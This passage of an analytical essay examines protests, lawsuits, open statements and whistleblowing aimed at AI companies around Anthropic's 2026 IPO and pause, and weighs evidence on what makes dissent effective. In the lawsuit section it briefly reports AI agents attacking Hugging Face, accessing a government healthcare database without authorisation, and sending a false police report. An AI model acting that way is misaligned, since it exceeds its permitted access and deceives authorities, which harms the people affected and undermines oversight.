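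The November 2026 protest took place on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that there was a parallel protest in New York, and that the San Francisco protesters' worries ranged from an AI bubble to companies using models they can't control for their own research. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke to the crowd. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) reports that police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. Anthropic's website already said that AI able to build its own successor was not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". This is close to what the protesters feared, but Anthropic did not agree to the ban they wanted.

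### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI, the consumer group Public Citizen and the children's online safety group Heat Initiative. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

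The plaintiffs present misuse as a central part of the case. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) accuses the companies of building systems that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with failures of control, incidents that no criminal or spy had asked for. They include the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a false report that an AI system sent to Philadelphia's police.

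For biological weapons, the opening pages rely mostly on the companies' own warnings. Amodei has described the danger of a large-scale biological attack, and Mark Zuckerberg has acknowledged concerns about "AI misuse related to cybersecurity and biorisk". The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's share prospectus, which said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss its own prospectus as alarmist. But if candid warnings help plaintiffs win, companies will publish fewer of them, and outsiders will know even less. A judge could reduce this problem by asking what each company did after issuing a warning, instead of treating the warning as an admission.

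California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws. In this case, the plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence at all. No statute plainly forbids either of these, so the plaintiffs have to persuade the court that the danger makes them unlawful.

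The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from these models. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible, although the court will want to know what work they gave up. The law allows injunctions and the return of money but not damages, which is one reason the suit asks for a halt rather than compensation.

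The remedy the plaintiffs seek may be the weakest part of their case. A judge could accept all their claims about the break-ins and still order something much narrower, such as keeping test systems off the internet. On biological weapons, a judge might require outside testing of the filters before each release. That would be a large gain for people worried about misuse, even if the plaintiffs considered it a defeat.

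Bot Mutiny noted that by 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. The companies did not immediately answer Swenson's requests for comment.

### "Not a safe AI company"

A day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a short declaration against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its own pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The declaration is concerned with loss of control and the concentration of power, and does not mention fraud, hacking or other misuse.

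In their announcement, the organisers said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Outsiders can check the first claim against the share prospectus and the second against drafts of the bills.

Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Hendrycks called it a coalition of people who "disagree on almost everything". The list is impressive but hard to interpret, because the wording suits both a safety researcher who might object that Anthropic is racing and an accelerationist who might object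 that it lobbies for regulation. Some of those involved also have ties to competitors. Hendrycks advises xAI, and Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded it. These ties may help explain why the statement singles out Anthropic even though its introduction says that rivals are in the same race, but they are no reason to dismiss the claims that can be checked.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement point by point. Asked about the company's split with the safety movement, a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had sought a "race to the top on safety" and wanted to show that careful development could succeed commercially. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after Coxon resigned, the company had pointed to its tests for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and to its scaling policy, which sets out when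 to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The tests are relevant to misuse, but the policy is a weaker defence because part of the organisers' complaint is that Anthropic removed its promise to pause from that policy in February.

One outside critic, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, did concentrate on misuse. When Anthropic changed the policy, she said the company had always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to present harm. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* mentions fraud schemes, attempts to write malware, and the theft of Mexican government data, all with Claude's help. A company could respond to this criticism with specific remedies, such as faster detection of criminal accounts, without giving up its next model. The criticism drew far less attention than the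 statement did.

### Why disruption can lose support and still help

Blocking a company's doors gets protesters on the news but also annoys people. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about protesters who used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five. The effect hardly depended on people's earlier political views. Readers thought the extreme tactics immoral, felt less in common with the protesters, and withdrew their support.

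Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) then tested how one group's radical tactics affect support for other groups in the same movement. In two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change, participants read about a moderate group and another group whose tactics were either moderate or radical. Support for the moderate group was higher when the other group's tactics were radical, but radical aims did not have this effect. The same moderate group looked more reasonable beside a group with radical tactics, and participants identified with it more.

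The two results are compatible because the first concerns the people who block the road and the second concerns their allies. Whether the movement as a whole benefits depends partly on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Suppose a moderate group gains g points of support among people who can, and loses l points among people who lump everyone together. If d is the share of the public that can tell the difference, the moderates gain overall when

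d × g > (1 − d) × l, or d > l/(g + l)

PauseAI keeps its protests lawful and is a separate organisation from Stop AI, whose members block doors. Suppose, using invented figures, that Stop AI's protests raise support for PauseAI by 4 points among people who know the groups are separate and lower it by 6 points among people who don't. More than 60% of the public would have to know the difference for PauseAI to gain support overall. That could be a problem, because few people who see a headline about arrests will know that the groups are separate.

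These online experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a description, not whether a company changed anything. Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge that extreme tactics can raise awareness and put pressure on institutions, which is why they call their finding a dilemma. A group that needs voters to support a new law has more to lose from unpopularity than one trying to embarrass a single company.

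### Violence

The evidence against violence is stronger, though less of it concerns companies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018) found in an experiment with 800 people that violence by anti-racist protesters lowered support for them and raised support for the white nationalists they were confronting. Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. Wasow separated the effect of the violence from other differences between places by using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics.

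Violence by a few people can also hurt a peaceful campaign for the same cause. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence between 1900 and 2006. Having an armed group on the same side had no consistent direct effect on whether a peaceful campaign succeeded, but it tended to reduce participation, which was a major source of the campaigns' strength. Violence can sometimes increase support, though campaigners can't count on it. After the 1992 Los Angeles riot, local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools.

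A later attack in Madison is a closer parallel to the AI protests. In August 1970, nearly three years after the demonstration against Dow, four men bombed a university building that housed an Army-funded mathematics centre. They killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had nothing to do with the centre's work. Protest on the campus declined afterwards, though probably not only because of the bombing, since the United States was also withdrawing troops from Vietnam by then.

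In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI. The group said it had cut ties with him and was committed to nonviolence. Employees who experienced this are still likely to be warier of later protesters, including those who only want to ask about a misuse filter.

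## What makes dissent change decisions

Protesters and a company's own employees can get a lot of publicity without changing anything, so it helps to separate four outcomes. Attention means journalists, politicians or managers notice a complaint. A changed rule is a new law, policy or contract term, and a changed practice is a difference in what a company does. Less harm means fewer people suffer from misuse than otherwise would have.

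A newspaper could report the tester's finding that the company's model poses as a bank in 60 of 200 attempts, and the company could respond by promising never to launch a model that does this in more than 5 of 200. The company might then retrain the model until it meets that limit. But bank customers will lose less money only if the fraudsters neither find another trick nor switch to another company's model.

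Newspaper articles and new laws are public, but companies' practices are harder to see from outside. Measuring harm also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the change. For a common crime such as fraud, a company could switch on a stronger filter for a random half of its accounts and compare the confirmed frauds in each half, although some fraudsters might move to the unprotected half. Estimating the effect on rare disasters is nearly impossible. If a better filter cuts the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without an attack rises only from 90% to 95%, so nobody could tell from ten quiet years whether the filter had helped.

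Few people have a reason to measure whether dissent reduces harm. A company that measures the harm its products do creates evidence for plaintiffs, and campaigners can celebrate a new law as soon as it passes, without checking whether it works.

### Near and Miceli's test of success

The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli wrote in 1995 that whistleblowing is effective to the extent that the wrongful practice is "terminated at least partly because of whistleblowing and within a reasonable time frame". Attention alone doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a new policy that everyone ignores. The definition fits practices that a company can simply stop, such as bribery, better than it fits weak safeguards, which can improve by degrees. For example, a filter that misses 30% of dangerous requests can be improved to miss 10%. A better measure for safeguards is how much of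 the gap the company closes before anyone exploits it.

Near and Miceli expected the success of whistleblowing to depend largely on power. A warning should work better if the whistleblower is credible, the organisation needs her, her evidence is convincing, and the organisation does not depend much on the practice she objects to. Reporting to someone powerful should help only if that person supports her. For example, a chief executive who has promised investors a launch date has power but may not support the whistleblower.

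*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) reviews field tests, which have given mixed results. In three studies of US federal employees and North American auditors, Miceli and Near found no significant difference in effectiveness between internal and external reports. In 33 legal cases about employees fired for whistleblowing, Terry Dworkin and Melissa Baucus found that external reports led to investigations and reforms more often, partly because most of the internal whistleblowers had complained to managers involved in the wrongdoing. A study of the Norwegian public sector found little support for the power model.

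Vandekerckhove and Phillips also analysed 868 cases from a British advice line, the same records that Beri and Baker compared with their famous whistleblowers. The callers had raised their concerns 1,516 times, 81% of them internally. Callers most often reported that nobody did anything. The share who thought they had prompted a serious investigation rose from 16% at the first attempt to 25% at the second. Regulators seemed more effective when somebody else had already heard the concern. Internal audit teams and hotlines prompted more investigations than most other recipients, but in at least half of these cases the whistleblower did not trust the investigation.

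Advice-line records understate how often whistleblowing works. The rise from 16% to 25% may not show that persistence helps, since people with better evidence are probably more likely to try again. Still, it is normal for an employee's first report to change nothing. If the launch is three weeks away, she may have time for only one more attempt, which should probably be to someone more independent than her manager.

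### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with the wrongdoing, whereas advice-line records start with the whistleblower. They collected 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004, and read about 800 articles on each to find out who first brought it to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board.

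| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Most of the rest came from financial analysts. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. They credited whoever started the chain of events, even if the press called someone else the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than the famous insider Sherron Watkins.

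Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15–30% of the money it recovers, which makes rewards more likely in healthcare. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds there and 14% elsewhere. They took serious risks, since 82% of those who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

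These shares are a poor forecast for AI because weak safeguards differ from fraud. Fraud breaks a law, and several groups make money by finding it, while few people besides criminals profit from finding a weak filter. Exposure also does more to stop fraud, because a false statement about earnings stops working once investors disbelieve it, whereas a model with a weak filter is just as useful to a criminal after a newspaper has described it. Stock prices fell by about 20% around the time the frauds were revealed.

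Employees probably expose a larger share of the safeguard failures that become known, because so few other people can inspect safeguards. But a regulator relying on employees alone would have missed more than four-fifths of these frauds, which is a good argument for giving outside testers access too.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 22 cases

In March 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) published a collection of six named cases and 16 anonymous ones. For the named cases, it reports that "100% of cases resulted in company impact", and it wrote in its newsletter that every one led to some change at the company. However, AIWI counts public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and adds that the effectiveness of the changes "remains uncertain".

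A harder test is whether the product or project that the whistleblower objected to ended, which happened in one case out of six. In 2018 the research scientist Jack Poulson resigned from Google over Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after about a month of asking for answers internally. He was worried about surveillance by an authoritarian government, which is misuse by a state. Google said that the work was exploratory and not close to a launch, and told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project. But many of Poulson's colleagues were protesting too, and The Intercept had revealed Dragonfly before he resigned, so by the standard that Dyck and colleagues applied to Enron, he was not the one who exposed it.

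In the other five cases the company carried on, usually with some changes:

- Microsoft kept Copilot Designer on the market after Shane Jones's complaints.
- Facebook kept running the platforms that Frances Haugen had criticised.
- OpenAI dropped the exit agreements that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, but went on building the systems he considered dangerous.
- Google kept developing large language models after Timnit Gebru left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on their risks, such as bias. Google said the paper fell short of its standards and that it had accepted her resignation. She says it fired her.
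- Tesla kept selling its driver-assistance software after Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns, which were about accidents. AIWI says he contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. The recall was a software update, and the US regulator had been investigating since 2021. Tesla agreed to it while disputing the regulator's analysis.

This test is too harsh in some cases. Krupski, for example, wanted safer cars and did not ask Tesla to stop making them. But the test shows that the word "impact" covers a wide range of outcomes.

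The anonymous cases in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* show less change than the named ones. Seven of the 16 entries list only publicity or criticism under results, such as adding to a "narrative" about OpenAI. Only one of the 16, on Meta's chatbot rules, lists a change by the company to the rule or practice at issue. Several entries, including one on delays in building data centres, are not about safeguards.

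AIWI also gives whistleblowers generous credit when it notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after an article in which former employees described the company's handling of sexual images. Prosecutors very probably planned the search before the article appeared, because they had been investigating Musk's social network X since January 2025.

Case selection explains much of the 100% impact rate. AIWI reasonably chose its 22 cases by subject rather than success, but it could consider only publicly known cases. If publicity counts as impact, nearly all such cases will have had an impact. AIWI also asked the whistleblowers to review and endorse their stories but did not contact the companies, which might have disputed some of the credit.

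Other collections have the same problem. In *Summary and Conclusions*, Apaza, Chang and colleagues judged every case in their international study effective except the Japanese one. Beri and Baker's sample has the problem too, and its successes may not have lasted, since at least 53% of the cases involved organisations that later had another whistleblower. But most of the organisations were very large, and one with tens of thousands of employees will probably have another whistleblower whatever it does.

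### Eleven cases compared

Comparing cases from different fields makes it easier to include failures. In the table below, a warning has specific evidence if outsiders could check that evidence, and scarce labour if the people objecting were hard to replace and might have stopped work. Power to act means the warning reached those who made the final decision. Allies are colleagues who openly agreed and still worked there. A remedy is easy if it would have taken little money or time and caused the organisation little embarrassment.

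| Case and concern | Specific evidence | Scarce labour | Power to act | Allies inside | Cheap remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 (not misuse) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Board's decision reversed |
| Project Maven, 2018 (military use) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Changed practice and rule; rule later dropped |
| Google's Gemini deal, 2026 (military use) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Attention |
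| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 (mainly harm the company allowed) | Yes | No | Yes | Not known | Yes | Changed rule and practice |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 (silencing of staff) | Yes | No | Yes | Not known | Yes | Changed rule and practice |
| Copilot Designer, 2024 (misuse and malfunction) | Yes | No | Yes | None known | Partly | Small change in practice |
| Tumbler Ridge account, 2025 (violence by a user) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changed rule, after eight deaths |
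| Facebook's fake networks, 2018–20 (political misuse) | Yes | No | Yes | Not known | Yes | Changed practice, after about a year |
| OpenAI's shortened tests, 2025 (largely misuse) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Attention; effect on practice unclear |
| Challenger launch, 1986 (accident) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No change before launch |
| Szilard petition, 1945 (use of the atomic bomb) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No change |

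The two warnings that never reached the final decision-makers achieved nothing in time, even though both had inside support. Of the nine that did reach them, seven led to some change. In each of those seven, either the organisation could do at least part of what people asked without giving up much, or it risked losing staff it could not easily replace. Specific evidence was common among both successes and failures. OpenAI's staff succeeded without any in 2023 because almost the whole company was threatening to leave, which fits Pinckney and Trilling's finding on noncooperation.

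Some cases don't fit the pattern because the company acted late. Facebook had good evidence from Sophie Zhang and could easily have acted on it, but still took about a year to deal with each of two networks. OpenAI's leaders heard their employees' concerns about the Tumbler Ridge user months before the attack. The change there came after eight deaths, so it hardly counts as effective whistleblowing by Near and Miceli's definition.

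Eleven cases can't settle much, because five yes-or-no conditions combine in 32 ways and most of those combinations do not appear in the table. There is also a risk of judging a remedy easy to adopt just because a company adopted it. Comparing demands within a single case avoids some of these problems. Microsoft quickly blocked several of the prompts that Jones had complained about but did not withdraw the product. Google let the Maven contract lapse but would not give up military work. Each company faced the same evidence and publicity for both demands, and met the one that was easier to meet.

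Publicity may be a sixth condition. Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft all acted within days or weeks of a press report or a reporter's questions, and studies of boycotts have also found that companies concede more when the media pay attention. But the table probably exaggerates the effect of publicity, because successes that nobody writes about, such as a manager having a filter fixed in an afternoon, seldom enter a comparison like this one.

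An employee could use the pattern by asking for both a small change this week and a larger one by a fixed date. The company might make the small change and treat the matter as closed, so she should say in writing, when she makes the request, that the small change would not be enough.

### The whistleblower clauses in SB 53

California's SB 53 is one of the largest achievements attributed to AI insiders. AIWI lists it as an outcome of Kokotajlo's case and the "right to warn" letter. AIWI's newsletter first says that his case influenced the law, but later makes the better-supported statement that the direct link to its policy impact "is unknown".

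There is some evidence that the letter influenced the law, which requires the kind of anonymous channel to the board that the signatories had asked for and covers some dangers even when no other law is broken. The signatories did not get protection for going public.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may also have come from SB 1047, an earlier AI bill also written by Senator Scott Wiener. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, four months before the letter, and the governor vetoed it that September. Comparing SB 1047's drafts from before and after June would show whether the letter changed its whistleblower clauses.

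The expert report that the governor commissioned after the veto could also have had an influence, by making him more willing to sign. In it, Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protections among the key ways to make AI companies more open, although they did not endorse any particular bill. The report cannot have been the source of the clauses, because Wiener announced them in late February 2025, before the draft report appeared on 18 March.

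The clauses were also easy for legislators to agree on. LawAI argues that whistleblower protections have "genuine bipartisan appeal" and so a real chance of becoming law. They burden companies much less than a limit on what they may build would. Wiener might have included them even if Kokotajlo had left OpenAI quietly.

Kokotajlo and the other signatories most likely gave legislators a vivid example of a problem they already had reasons to address. That contribution is real but smaller than AIWI's summary suggests. SB 53 has changed the rules, but it may not have changed what happens when a tester reports a weak filter. *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process*, an older article that compared US states with and without whistleblower statutes, found that legal procedures did not seem to make organisations respond better to whistleblowers. Procedures that organisations had designed themselves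 worked better. This does not prove that laws are useless, because an organisation that sets up a good procedure may simply be better run.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced two measures that are easy to confuse. According to his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The training delay mostly addresses control, though it also addresses the misuse risk that someone steals a model and strips out its safeguards. The release pause addresses misuse, and AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) describes its purpose as making models harder for bad actors to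 exploit.

Anthropic's training delay and its reassignment of staff are both changes in practice, at least for now. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough. Models already on sale remain available, so neither measure stops a criminal who is using one of them.

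Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the main risks of AI, and Anthropic had published its own account of spies and thieves using Claude. Having studied those cases, the company would have had good reason to improve its filters whatever its critics said. But Amodei also argues in the November essay that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and someone who believes this will naturally describe a pause as a choice rather than a concession.

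Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally. Jacob Coxon had resigned in September, the "not a safe AI company" statement had appeared on 18 November, and Axios had reported employees' doubts about unreleased models on 24 November. This timing is consistent with pressure from dissenters having influenced Anthropic. But nearly all of them were worried about loss of control, so their pressure explains the training delay better than a pause to fix misuse filters. The Axios article probably did not cause even the delay, because Anthropic's reply to it already mentioned one.

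Anthropic may have had commercial reasons for the pause. Its shares rose on the news. In September, before the company went public, Karpf (2026) had observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the AI race while its chief executive called for a slower one. A leader can wait more easily than a company that is catching up. Amodei could not be sure how investors would react, so the rise does not reveal his motive. But it makes the pause weaker evidence of sincerity than a decision that hurt the company would have been.

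Employees may also have persuaded Anthropic in private. If the people who maintain the filters showed Amodei poor test results and he held back a release, internal objection would clearly have succeeded, but outsiders could not tell this apart from the company's own account. Dated records of who first proposed the pause, and which results they cited, could distinguish the two. Without those records, it is reasonable to think public dissent influenced the training delay, but there is little evidence that it caused the release pause.

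The pause in general release will be easier to judge when it ends. Outsiders will be able to see whether Anthropic's filters improved only if the company publishes how often they failed before and after the pause.

### Secrecy, lost critics and rivals

Dissent can also make safeguards worse. After a leak, a company may let fewer people see its test results, which makes another leak less likely but also leaves fewer employees who can notice a mistake. OpenAI's tool for tracing leaks probably discourages some people who have never leaked anything.

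Companies can pressure outside critics too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, asking about their funding, their contacts with Elon Musk and their discussions of SB 53. These critics were mainly concerned with regulation and OpenAI's corporate structure, not misuse. According to AIWI, one lost its insurance coverage. OpenAI, which was in a legal fight with Musk, said it wanted to know whether he was behind some of the criticism. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

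Critics inside a company may lose their positions just as they start to have an effect. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that in the advice-line cases, formal punishment and dismissal became more common with successive attempts to raise a concern. Executives received the most support at their first attempt. Managers received the least, and they and administrative staff were the most likely to lose their jobs. Managers may have fared badly because a complaint is threatening when it comes from a manager who can explain it well.

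A successful protest can also remove critics. When OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back as chief executive, most of the directors who had been willing to overrule him left the board. Whatever the merits of his dismissal, employees who later had complaints about him faced a board that knew what had happened to the previous one.

The most serious limit on how much a company's refusal reduces harm is that a rival may do the work instead. This happened after Google left Project Maven, after Dow stopped making napalm, and when Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms. Companies can be replaced much as employees can. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival takes over. If the rival's safeguards are equally good, the refusal prevents 10% of the expected harm. If they are weaker and the rival would do 20% more harm, the refusal raises expected harm by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

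A refusal can still delay the work or encourage other companies to refuse, but stopping it would require many of them to refuse. If five rivals could take the work and each decides independently, each must be about 87% likely to refuse for there to be an even chance that none takes it (0.87⁵ ≈ 50%). Employees who want to reduce harm, and not only their own company's part in it, therefore have good reason to seek a law or agreement that also binds competitors.
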